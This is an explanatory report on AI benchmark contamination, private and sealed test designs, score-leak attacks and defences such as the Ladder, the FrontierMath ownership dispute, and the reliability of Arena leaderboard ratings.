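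In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues built GSM1k to match the school mathematics test GSM8K in how often people solved the problems, the number of steps and the size of the answers. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite drops of up to 13% from GSM8K to GSM1k for model families such as Mistral, while a later version of the GSM1k study gives a maximum of 8%. GSM1k has about 1,200 questions and GSM8K has 1,319, so the standard error of the difference between two scores near 80% is about 1.6 points, and chance alone is unlikely to explain an 8-point drop. A general difference in difficulty is also an unlikely explanation, because the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Contamination is the most plausible cause of the largest drops, although training on many similar problems could have a related effect.

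Kocyigit and colleagues could separate these causes better because they had a clean version of each model. They added translations from the 2023 edition of a yearly competition to the training data and used the 2024 edition as the uncontaminated comparison. Any difference in difficulty between the two editions affected the clean and contaminated models alike. On average, contamination raised scores by up to 26 BLEU points more on the 2023 texts than on the 2024 texts, so the models had mostly learned those particular translations rather than how to translate better.

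SWE-Bench Pro has a public part from open-source projects and a commercial part from companies' private code, which web crawlers cannot reach. A lower score on the commercial part could be due to contamination of the public part, but it could also arise because private code may use unfamiliar internal tools, have less documentation or come from other kinds of software. With 731 public and 276 commercial tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points for scores near 50%, so a gap of less than 7 points could easily be due to chance. Comparing the gaps of different models is more informative, because if one model loses 15 points on the commercial part and an equally strong one loses 5, harder tasks alone don't explain the difference well.

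Rewording the original questions takes less work than writing new ones and keeps the difficulty nearly constant. *CleanScore* (2026) uses this method to measure how much a model benefits from the exact published wording. The method cannot detect everything a model gained from seeing the test, since a model that remembers the idea behind a question may also solve the reworded version. An entirely new test can also reveal whether a model depends on familiar types of problem, but only if it differs enough from the old one. In the MuSR experiment, a new test built by the same method as the original would probably have shown no gap between the two scores.

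### Effects on rankings

Contamination often raises scores without changing the order of the models. Tan and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Xiao and Cheng whose title states this finding, *Contamination inflates scores but rarely reorders large language model leaderboards*. Tan and colleagues' own results fit this pattern. Models that predicted new technical text better also tended to score higher on the old public test MMLU, and the rank correlation had an absolute value of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. However, the 80 models range from about half a billion to 36 billion parameters, and larger models usually do better on both measures. The correlation is therefore little help in comparing two models of similar strength.

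The order is probably stable partly because developers collect much of the same web text, so a leaked test reaches most models. In the experiment by Bordt and colleagues, the four models kept their order when all of them had seen 4 or 12 copies. At 144 copies, every model scored above 95% and the order changed, with the smallest model slightly ahead of the other three.

Unequal exposure can change a ranking much sooner. In the same experiment, the smallest model scored 56.9% on questions it had seen 12 times, while the largest, with about 13 times as many parameters, scored 52.1% on questions it had never seen.

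## Private test sets: designs, leaks and trust

Withholding a test from the public keeps its questions off the web, but a developer may still see them when the evaluator runs the test. A notice for a discussion at the machine-learning conference ICLR argues that contamination becomes "impossible by design" if a model has never seen a benchmark and so cannot train on it. That holds only if the developer never gets a chance to record the questions, and most tests of commercial models give it that chance. Even when the developer cannot record the questions, the scores can leak information about the test.

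### Who sees the questions, answers and scores

Kaggle contests run submitted programs on hidden tasks, and NIST tests face recognition software in a similar way. Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, runs a group of private leaderboards called SEAL. Other test owners hide only the answers, or write new questions after a model's training ends.

| Design | What the developer sees | Leak it stops | Leak that remains |
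|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed test (Kaggle, NIST) | Scores | Training on the questions or answers | Tuning to repeated scores |
| Semi-private set (ARC-AGI) | Questions during the test, and scores | Collection from the web | Storage on the developer's servers |
| Withheld answers (part of FrontierMath) | Questions and scores | Training on the official solutions | Training on solutions the developer works out |
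| Private company board (SEAL) | Questions during the test, and scores | Collection from the web | Storage on the developer's servers, and favouritism by the owner |
| Fresh questions | Questions once the test begins | Training before the test | Training of later models |

### Sealed tests

In a sealed test, developers submit their software to the test's owner, who runs it on a computer the developers cannot access, so they never see the questions. Truong and colleagues describe how NIST tests face recognition this way. Companies submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them all on the same secret data, which it often keeps secret even after the test. It publishes detailed results, including analyses of errors and demographic bias.

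The ARC Prize contests on Kaggle also work this way. ARC-AGI-2 consists of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark has 120 semi-private tasks, which commercial models have also attempted, and 120 private ones. For the 2025 contest, ARC Prize used the semi-private tasks for the live leaderboard and scored entries on the private tasks only once, after the contest closed. Teams had to publish their code before receiving their official private scores.

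The winning private score that year was 24.03%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the next winner reached 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%. Leaked questions are very unlikely to explain this jump, because the programs run offline and only a few trusted parties can access the private tasks.

Sealing a test has drawbacks, though. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes an ARC-AGI-2 entry that had to finish within twelve hours on four modest graphics processors. To fit an open model with 176 billion parameters onto them, Frieder removed some of its specialised subnetworks and stored the others at three bits per parameter. The score therefore partly measures how well a team can compress a model. Companies with closed models rarely let anyone else run them, so a sealed test usually leaves out the strongest models.

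### How scores leak a hidden set

A sealed test releases only scores, but entrants can use them to learn about the answers. If a contest reports exact scores, an entrant can answer one question and leave the rest blank. Any score above zero means that the answer was right.

Random guesses can reveal even more. Suppose a hidden set has 500 yes/no questions, and an entrant submits 100 answer sheets filled in at random. The sheets average 50%, but with a standard error of 2.2 points, some will score 53% and others 47%. The entrant reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, so that nearly all the sheets are now slightly better than chance on this particular set. The entrant then takes the majority answer to each question. For k sheets and n questions, the expected score of the combined sheet is about

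Φ(√(2k / πn)) = Φ(0.36) ≈ 64%

where Φ is the bell-curve probability used earlier for the best of several tries. Simply keeping the best of the 100 sheets would give about 56%. On new questions, the combined sheet's method would be back at 50%.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt analysed this attack in 2015 and proposed a defence called the Ladder. With a step size of 5 points, it works as follows:

1. The operator starts each entrant's displayed best score at zero.
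2. When an entry arrives, the operator scores it on the hidden set without showing the result.
3. If the score beats the displayed best by more than 5 points, the board shows the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of 5.
4. Otherwise, the board shows the old best score again.

In the example, the first random sheet might score 51%, which the board would show as 50%. The next sheet has to score above 55% to change the displayed score, and only about one in 90 does. The entrant can no longer tell a sheet that scored 53% from one that scored 47%, so the majority vote stops working.

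The displayed score can rise at most 20 times, however many entries someone submits, which limits what entrants can learn from the board. Blum and Hardt proved that with a suitable step size, k entries and n tasks, the displayed best score stays within about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true best, apart from a constant factor. Because k appears only inside the logarithm, many extra entries do little harm. But for 100 entries and 120 tasks, the expression is about 43 points, so the guarantee is useful only for much larger test sets. A fixed step also hides real improvements smaller than the step. Blum and Hardt therefore proposed a version that sets the step from the noise in the comparison between the new entry and the previous best.

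Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published a related method in 2015, the reusable holdout. It is meant for a researcher who can see one set of data, the training set, and wants to check many models against a hidden one:

1. The researcher submits a model, and a program measures its accuracy on both sets.
2. If the two results differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds random noise, the program returns the training result.
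3. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden result with some noise added and deducts one query from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

With a threshold of about 4 points, the reusable holdout returns a score of 80% for a model that scores 80% on the training set and 79% on the hidden set. The researcher could have calculated that figure from the training set, so it reveals almost nothing about the hidden set. If the model scores 80% and 65%, the method returns a score near 65%, and the researcher learns that the model was overfitted, meaning that it had adapted to the particular data it was trained on. Dwork and colleagues tested the method on random labels, which no model can predict better than chance. After a researcher had repeatedly used an ordinary hidden set to choose variables, the accuracy measured on that set was above 60%, while the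 reusable holdout correctly gave about 50%.

An AI benchmark could use its public tasks in place of the training set, but this works best when the public and private tasks are equally difficult, and in many benchmarks they are not.

In practice, entrants in ordinary contests seem to overfit less than the theory allows. In 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the live and final results of more than 100 Kaggle contests. Entrants could tune their models to the live results but not to the final ones. The researchers found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The ImageNet study described earlier reached a similar conclusion about years of tuning to one test.

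Kaggle usually limits daily entries, and most entrants are trying to build better models rather than extract the answers. Many contests also have thousands of test items. The results are less reassuring for a benchmark with 55 or 120 tasks, where luck raises the best of several scores much more. ARC Prize limits this risk by warning developers in its testing policy that its evaluations are not meant for repeated rounds of improvement.

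### Questions on a developer's server

A commercial model runs on computers that its developer controls. Encryption protects a question on the way there, but the server has to decrypt it before the model can process it, and the developer can then store a copy. The evaluator keeps the answer key, but the developer could get answers from experts or a stronger model.

Interactive tests expose more than static ones. In ARC-AGI-3, the evaluator sends the model a new picture of the game after each move, so a log of a successful run contains both the task and a solution.

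Training on a few stored tasks can noticeably raise a model's score. If a model would normally solve half of 120 tasks, and its developer trains it to solve 12 of them perfectly, its expected score rises from 50% to 55%.

The usual defence is a no-logging agreement, such as the one ARC Prize requires. The agreement gives the company a legal reason to delete the questions, but outsiders cannot check that it has done so. ARC Prize also leaves web search off, since a model's search queries could reveal private tasks to other websites.

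A no-logging requirement can also prevent an independent test if the developer insists on keeping the data, unless the test's owner gives up some secrecy. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic required data retention for Claude Fable 5. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests under that condition. The Decoder later cited an ARC Prize figure of about 20% for Anthropic's "Fable-class" models on ARC-AGI-3, so the two organisations may have found a solution.

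Evaluators have more choice about where to run open models, because any company can host them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch tested DeepSeek-V3.2 through the hosting company Fireworks for data security. On public benchmarks, the model did equally well on Fireworks and on DeepSeek's own service. But so many requests to Fireworks failed that Epoch tested only 100 random problems from Tiers 1–3 and retried each until it finished. Using 100 problems instead of 290 makes the standard error about 1.7 times as large.

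Rotation, the regular replacement of old tasks, limits how long a stored task remains useful. ARC Prize releases a new version of its benchmark roughly once a year. According to Truong and colleagues, SEAL also blocks models that may have seen its prompts through an API. But rotation cannot undo an existing leak, and it complicates comparisons over time because new tasks may be harder or easier than the old ones.

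Canary strings do little against this kind of leak because they normally sit in the benchmark's files, and a harness sends only the question. An evaluator could add the string to every prompt so that the developer can filter those prompts out of future training data. This works only if the developer does the filtering, and it tells the developer that the request is part of a test.

ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing scores on public and semi-private tasks. Anyone can train on the public tasks, so if the gap between the two scores narrows over time, the semi-private tasks may have been exposed too. But the gap also narrows when models approach full marks on both sets. Interpreting it also requires knowing which set is harder. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the public games as easier, but its current testing policy describes them as harder.

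ARC Prize also uses the gap between public and semi-private scores to check submissions from outside researchers. On ARC-AGI-2, it accepts a new score only if the two are within 3 points of each other. For a score near 50% on 120 tasks, the standard error is about 4.6 points. If the tasks were a simple random sample, at least half of honest submissions at that level would fail the check by chance. ARC Prize has closely matched the difficulty of the two sets, which should reduce this problem but probably does not remove it.

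### Fresh questions and familiar types

A question written after a model's training has ended cannot have been in its training data. Truong and colleagues cite an example from 2023, when GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older Codeforces problems and none of ten recent ones. The test's owner can publish such questions once the test is over, which lets outsiders check the answer key, but the next test then needs new questions.

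Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on open problems describes questions that mathematicians have not yet solved. The answers can't leak because no one knows them. A program checks each proposed solution, and Epoch sells access to these programs on the same terms to everyone. Each solved problem shrinks the benchmark, so Epoch uses the fees to help pay for more problems.

Some owners generate new questions from templates instead, for example by changing the numbers in a word problem. This stops a model from reciting a stored answer, but the model can still practise the type of problem. In the MuSR experiment described earlier, training on half the questions improved scores on the other half just as much.

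*ARC-AGI-3* argues that developers can exploit the similarity between private and public tasks even when the private set never leaks. They can have a model generate new tasks in the style of the public ones and solve them, check the solutions with a program, and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such tasks, few private tasks will be unfamiliar. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its first two benchmarks, whether or not developers intended it.

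Its evidence is a passage in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt represented the coloured grids as numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colours, yet the model called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", the colours ARC-AGI gives those numbers. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC-AGI material. But the public tasks use the same colours, so the passage does not show that private tasks had leaked or how much the score rose because of practice.

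For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation therefore published only 25 games and kept 110 back, half of them semi-private and half fully private. For ARC-AGI-2, it had published about ten tasks for every private one. The foundation also designed the private ARC-AGI-3 games to use different mechanics from the public ones. These changes should make practising on the public games less useful, although a developer can still learn general habits from them, such as how to explore an unknown game efficiently. Whether that counts as overfitting or as a real ability depends on what the test is supposed to measure.

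### Who owns FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. It later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the benchmark's 300 problems. OpenAI also had access to the problems and solutions, except for a planned holdout set. Epoch could test any model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. The investor Nat Friedman had funded an earlier pilot.

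Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but got permission only shortly before OpenAI presented its model o3 on 20 December. OpenAI used FrontierMath to promote o3, which scored 25.2% in OpenAI's own test, compared with a previous best of 2.0%. Epoch then acknowledged OpenAI's support, but it did not yet disclose that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to most of the solutions.

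More than 60 mathematicians had helped create the problems. The Decoder, citing a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that they had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and that most believed only Epoch would use their work. Epoch has since acknowledged that its contract allowed it to tell them that an AI company was sponsoring the project. It told some of them, but not systematically, and did not name the company.

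After the arrangement became public in January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that Epoch should have pushed harder for transparency. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed o3's score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on a holdout set, which was still in development.

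There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders cannot check whether it complied. As Besiroglu described it, the agreement covers only training. Epoch AI later wrote on an event page that OpenAI has the data "for evaluations". OpenAI could therefore test many versions of a model during development and keep those that do best. This would tune the model to the test without training on its problems, the kind of leak the Ladder is meant to limit.

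Epoch originally planned a holdout set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the division that applied in early 2026, before Epoch corrected the benchmark's errors:

| | Private problems | Questions OpenAI had | Solutions OpenAI had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

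"Held out" therefore has two meanings. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI had all the questions but not the solutions to 53 of them. In Tier 4, it had neither the questions nor the solutions for 20 problems.

### GPT-5.4 Pro on the held-out problems

If OpenAI's access had raised its scores, its models should do better on the problems whose solutions it had. Epoch made this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro. It published only percentages, but they correspond to the following counts:

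| | OpenAI had the solutions | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) |
| Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |

In Tiers 1–3, the model did about 10 points better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. It solved half of all 290 problems, so if access made no difference, the standard error of the gap would be

√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/237 + 1/53)) ≈ 7.6 points

The observed gap is about 1.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 17% of the time.

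In Tier 4, the 30-point gap is in the opposite direction, and the same calculation gives a probability of about 3%, but this method is unreliable with such small numbers. Under Fisher's exact test, which accounts for every way the 18 solved problems could be distributed among the 48, a split at least as unlikely as this one would occur about 7% of the time. Epoch reports that neither difference is statistically significant, though for Tier 4 that depends on the choice of test.

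Contamination cannot explain the Tier 4 gap, because GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems that OpenAI had never received. The 20 held-out problems may be easier, which would fit GPT-5 Pro's earlier results. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 Pro had solved eight Tier 4 problems at least once, and that five of them were held out. It had therefore solved 25% of the held-out problems and 11% of the others. The faulty answer keys that Epoch later corrected may also have affected the two groups unequally.

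Testing a model from another company, whose developer had access to neither group of problems, would help to settle the question. If that model also scored 30 points higher on the held-out problems, those problems are probably easier. If it did equally well on both groups, difficulty would be a poor explanation for the gap.

These comparisons also can't rule out a moderate benefit from access. The true effect would have to be about 21 points in Tiers 1–3, and about 40 points in Tier 4, to have an 80% chance of producing a significant result. A benefit of 10 points would probably go undetected in either group of tiers.

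Keeping a problem secret also does not guarantee that it is original. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one Tier 4 problem, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

### The case against secrecy

Keeping test questions secret can hide errors in them, such as those Epoch found in 42% of FrontierMath problems. It also prevents outsiders from repeating a test. When Epoch's FrontierMath results differed from OpenAI's, Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold, more computing power or a different selection of problems, but no outsider could run the full test to find out which.

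Outsiders cannot easily find wrong answers in a private test, and this problem is greatest when the owner deliberately selects questions that models get wrong. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) presents a benchmark from the company RWS in which models judge whether sentences in 30 languages are grammatical. Linguists wrote the sentences, checked each other's work and selected the hardest items. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the test items are private, outsiders cannot tell how much of the shortfall is due to real weaknesses and how much to disputed answers. A similar selection rule let many wrong answers into the key for Humanity's Last Exam, and outsiders found them because the questions were public.

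Conflicts of interest are also harder to detect in a private test. Scale AI runs SEAL and also sells training data to model developers. Truong and colleagues warn that this data may resemble Scale AI's tests, which would give its customers an advantage even if no test questions leaked. The same people may also write training data and judge the models' answers.

ARC Prize, which accepts donations from AI companies, has rules against conflicts of interest. It names its donors, gives them no access to the unpublished tasks and does not delay results at their request. Staff and board members with an interest in a company must stay out of decisions about its models. Three outside academics review the policy, but they do not check every result, so readers still have to trust the foundation to follow its rules.

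Advocates of full openness argue that any hidden part of a test favours whoever has access to it. They would publish everything and deal with contamination by constantly adding new questions. Publishing the whole test makes errors much easier to find, but experts may need days to write and check a single hard question.

### Private content and public design

Truong and colleagues propose a compromise in which the owner keeps a benchmark's content private, including the questions and answers, but publishes its design. The design is an account of what the benchmark is supposed to measure, with evidence that the scores measure it.

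One argument for keeping test content private comes from economics. In one economic model, an employer rewards a worker for two kinds of work but does not reveal in advance which will count for more. A worker who dislikes risk will then put effort into both. Similarly, a developer that does not know which skills a test will emphasise has a reason to improve its AI model more broadly. However, this conclusion depends on the assumptions. If preparing for a known test makes an AI model more useful, secrecy may discourage worthwhile work.

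The proposal is less clear about scoring rules. Truong and colleagues classify the rule for matching answers to the key, and the method of combining the results, as private content, but elsewhere they argue that the owner should disclose the scoring criteria and how it derives the scores. The argument for disclosure is more convincing. Readers cannot judge a score without knowing the rule behind it, as the GSM8K extraction rules showed, and publishing the rule would not reveal the questions.

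Publishing a test's design also does not reveal errors in its private questions, such as those in FrontierMath. The owner could let independent experts inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement and publish the error rate they find. The owner should also disclose who paid for the test, who owns it and who has seen which parts, since FrontierMath's contributors could not have learned this from a description of the questions.

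Truong and colleagues take the SAT, the American university entrance exam, as a precedent. Its owner, the College Board, keeps current questions secret and supervises the exam. It also publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well the scores predict university grades. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that AI testing differs in an important way, because an AI developer can store every question it receives, while students remember only a little of an exam.

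The comparison with the SAT fails in other ways too. The College Board controls the exam room, but a commercial model usually takes its test on its developer's own computers. The College Board can also compare scores with many students' later grades, while AI evaluators have far fewer models to study, and developers often replace those within months. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, owns the questions and could try most of them in advance, which no student can do with the SAT.

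## Leaderboards: what studies found and how an outsider can read one

Arena opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. It has no fixed test to keep secret, because its visitors write a new question for each comparison. According to Arena (2026), its text board ranked 427 models on 22 November 2026 from 9.2 million votes. Researchers have questioned how Arena treats the companies that compete on it and how firmly the votes support its rankings.

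### From votes to ratings

In the side-by-side votes described earlier, visitors can also declare a tie, and they see the models' names only after voting. Arena counts only votes cast while the names are hidden, according to its *FAQ*.

Simple win rates would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a rating R. On Arena's scale, the probability that A beats B is

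P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance of winning. A lead of 100 points means 64%, and a lead of 10 points means 51.4%.

Suppose model A wins 60 of 100 comparisons with model B, and B wins 70 of 100 with model C. The odds are 60/40 = 1.5 and 70/30 ≈ 2.33, so A leads B by 400 × log₁₀(1.5) ≈ 70 points and B leads C by about 147. A and C were never compared directly, but their ratings differ by about 218 points, which predicts that A would beat C 78% of the time.

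If A does meet C 100 times and wins only 70, no set of ratings fits all three results exactly. The program therefore calculates the ratings that make the full set of recorded votes most probable. A's lead over C falls to about 172 points, and its lead over B falls from 70 to 49, although A and B have not met again. Every rating depends partly on votes about other models.

Only differences between ratings matter, so Arena fixes one model's score to anchor the scale. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arena handled ties by counting each win as two wins and each tie as one win and one loss.

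A rating becomes more precise with more votes. Between two evenly matched models, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about seven rating points, so the standard error after n votes is roughly 347/√n. With 4,255 votes, the standard error is 5.3 points and the 95% interval is about ±10 points.

The method works best when each model is compared with a representative mix of other models. Researchers at the University of Michigan (2025) compared several rating systems and found Bradley-Terry accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons. With uneven numbers, a new model could look stronger than it was. Glicko, a system used in e-sports, gave the most consistent results. Arena kept Bradley-Terry, but LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the code it published for its leaderboards, reweights the data to treat models with few votes more fairly.

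Arena also adds terms to its statistical model to correct for known biases, much as Dubois and colleagues did for graders. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) announced that Arena would also count votes from some ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. In these votes, people favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if their own company's model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena estimates the size of each bias and removes it from the ratings.

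### Private variants and unequal data

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million votes from January 2024 to April 2025 on 243 models from 42 developers. They found that Arena let developers test unreleased models under codenames and publish only the score of the version they released. Meta had 27 private variants on the main board shortly before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on the image board. Between January and March 2025, Google had ten on the main board and the startup Reka had one, while academic laboratories had none.

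The researchers then tried the practice themselves. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Developers also had unequal access to data. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while a Reka model appeared in at most 3.3%. Over the whole period, Google's models received an estimated 19.2% of the data and OpenAI's 20.4%. A developer that serves its model through its own API sees every prompt sent to that model and can train on those prompts, which resemble the ones later visitors will write. Private variants bring in still more prompts. When the researchers went from one variant to three,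 the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

The researchers trained versions of one model with different amounts of Arena data to see whether it helps. The version trained without any won 23.5% of its comparisons on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena prompts, while the version with 70% Arena data in its training mixture won 49.9%. The Arena data did little to improve performance on other tasks.

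Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to visitors, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Most of the 205 were open models. A retired model keeps a rating based on old opponents and old prompts, which makes it harder to compare with newer models.

Eight of the study's 13 authors worked at Cohere or its research laboratory, and Cohere competes on Arena. They disclose this and explain that the project began when they noticed how rarely Arena showed one of their models. The other authors came from universities and a nonprofit institute.

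### Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several of these findings, and the published figures settle some of the disagreements.

One disagreement is over the share of data that goes to open models. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% and gave its own as 40.9%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. The published paper puts their share at 8.9% and the share of models that only offer downloadable weights at 29.7%. The total, 38.6%, is close to Arena's figure, so the two sides were mainly using different definitions.

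Arena also objected to the claim that private testing can add 100 points to a score. It is right that the figure comes from a simulation and not from Arena's votes. The researchers drew the strengths of imaginary variants from a bell curve whose width they chose, and a wider curve gives a higher maximum. The paper also reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary but about 50 points from 20 in the main text. The earlier best-of-k calculation implies that the variants' strengths have a standard deviation of about 65 points in the first case and only 27 in the second.

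Arena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. This is plausible if the variants are equally good, since the rough formula above gives about 14 points. Arena calls such boosts minimal. An 11-point lead is small in terms of win rate, since it means winning 51.6% of the time, but 11 points separated third place from tenth on the text board of November 2026.

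The advantage also fades as new votes arrive. If a model's 3,000 test votes still count toward its score, the lucky part of that score shrinks to about half its original size after 3,000 new votes and to a tenth after 27,000. Selection by luck is therefore mainly a problem in the first weeks after a release, when a new model also gets the most attention.

Singh and colleagues do not really disagree with Arena about the two identical copies. Each score had a margin of about 21 points, so the standard error of the difference was about 15, and a gap of 17 is unremarkable. Arena cites this as evidence that its scores were sound. Singh and colleagues had used the same gap to show, also correctly, that a developer can gain from noise by submitting a model twice. The 38-point gap between the two larger models is about 2.2 standard errors and probably reflects some real difference. Publishing the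 better of those two gives visitors a model they like more. Arena considers this a legitimate use of a benchmark. The remaining objection is that some developers did this far more than others.

It is harder to establish whether all developers had the same opportunity, because the vote data can show which of them used private testing but not which of them knew about it. Arena published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024 and says that any developer may submit variants as long as Arena has capacity. It had also helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI, though some of the nine were the researchers' own experiments. Arena also promised to state in future that every developer may test several variants, which suggests that the old rules had left this unclear.

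Arena objected that the training experiment measured gains on ArenaHard, which has 500 fixed prompts and an LLM judge, so a gain there is not a gain on Arena. Singh and colleagues note that the ArenaHard and Arena rankings have a correlation of 98.6%. That correlation describes models in general, and a model trained on Arena prompts could be an exception. It is still unknown how much training on Arena data would raise a model's real Arena score.

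Arena did not deny that it shows some models much more often, and said it favours the best models to give visitors a better experience. The developers of those models still get more prompts and narrower error margins.

Since September 2025, Arena has marked a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until the model gets enough votes after its release. It has not adopted the researchers' main recommendation, to publish every variant's score. Its FAQ still describes codenamed models whose scores appear only if the developer releases them.

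### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes someone would have to delete to change which model ranks first. Checking every combination of votes would take far too long, so their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models. It then deletes the most influential votes and recalculates all the ratings exactly. Because of this recalculation, every reversal it reports is real, though it may miss some fragile rankings.

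In a public set of 57,477 Arena votes, deleting two was enough. GPT-4-0125-preview had been first, and GPT-4-1106-preview took its place. In both deleted votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a much weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. The researchers ran the same check on other data:

| Data | Votes or games | Deletions that change first place |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) |
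| Professional basketball | 109,892 | 17 (0.015%) |
| Arena's web development board | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) |
| Arena's search board | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) |
| MT-bench, expert votes | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) |

The two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied before any votes were deleted, and the data were not enough to tell which was better, so the result does not prove that the wrong model was in first place. A surprising loss lowers a rating more than an expected one, but still only slightly. For a model with 5,000 votes, deleting one such loss raises the rating by roughly 0.15 points. Deleting two can therefore reverse a lead of about 0.3 points, while the standard error of each rating would be about 5 points.

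The deletions also do not show that the second model deserved first place, because the method picked those two votes out of 57,477 for favouring the leader. Deleting votes that hurt the leader could have widened its lead just as easily. Deleting two votes at random would almost certainly have left the order unchanged.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's rankings were less fragile because experts compared answers to 80 carefully designed questions. MT-bench also included only six models, so its top two may have been further apart. Replacing people with an LLM judge did not consistently make rankings more or less fragile.

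### Dishonest and careless votes

Anyone can vote on Arena, so someone could try to push a favoured model up the ranking. Huang and colleagues summarise the research on this. Rui Min and colleagues found that a few hundred dishonest votes among 1.7 million could noticeably change the top of the ranking. Another team showed that an attacker can often recognise a model from its answers, so hiding the models' names does not fully prevent manipulation. That team recommended requiring users to log in, limiting how fast they can vote, and looking for suspicious voting patterns.

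Careless votes do less harm per vote but are probably more common. If 10% of voters choose at random, a model that would have won 60% of its comparisons wins 59%, and a lead of 70 points shrinks to 63. Random votes mostly narrow the gaps between models, which matters where the gaps are already small. In one case study, replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

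Arena's changelog lists several defences. In September 2025 it began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. In January 2026 it became more consistent about filtering out votes where an answer reveals which model wrote it. Arena reports that this barely changed the rankings. Outsiders can only partly check these claims, because Arena publishes some of its voting data but not the full conversation logs.

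### Eight questions to ask about a leaderboard

The disputes about Arena and the problems with other benchmarks suggest a short list of checks.

1. **What did the grader judge, and how?** A preferred answer, a passed test and a verified proof are different achievements. No OpenAI model was among the top 15 on Arena's text board in November 2026, although GPT-6 Astra had led Epoch AI's index of benchmark results in September.
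2. **Who holds the questions?** Look for any developer that has seen them, including one that funded the test or received the questions while its model was answering them.
3. **Which harness and effort setting did the model use?** The label "High" or "Max" after a name is part of the result. Arena's coding board even lists some OpenAI models separately when they ran in OpenAI's own harness, Codex.
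4. **How many tasks or votes are behind the score?** Halving the error takes four times as many.
5. **What is the interval?** If two scores have margins a and b, the margin of their difference is about √(a² + b²). A difference smaller than that could easily be due to chance.
6. **Which version of the benchmark is it?** Arena changed how it calculates two of the measures on its agent board within two weeks in autumn 2026, so older scores on those measures are not comparable.
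7. **How many tries did the developer have?** This includes private variants and repeated submissions as well as several attempts at each question.
8. **Who paid?** Check who funded the test, who ran it, and whether either sells something to the companies in the ranking.

Few leaderboards publish enough to answer all eight questions. If a leaderboard gives no confidence interval, a reader can estimate one from the number of tasks, using the standard error formula given earlier. An undisclosed number of tries is harder to adjust for, but it is a reason to give a narrow lead less weight, especially for a new model.

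### Two neighbours at the top of the text board

On 30 November 2026, the Chinese technology site IT之家 published Arena's standings for the previous week in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a regular summary of the boards. Two Google models led the text board:

| Model | Rating | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1,527 ± 10 | 4,255 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1,520 ± 5 | 28,856 |

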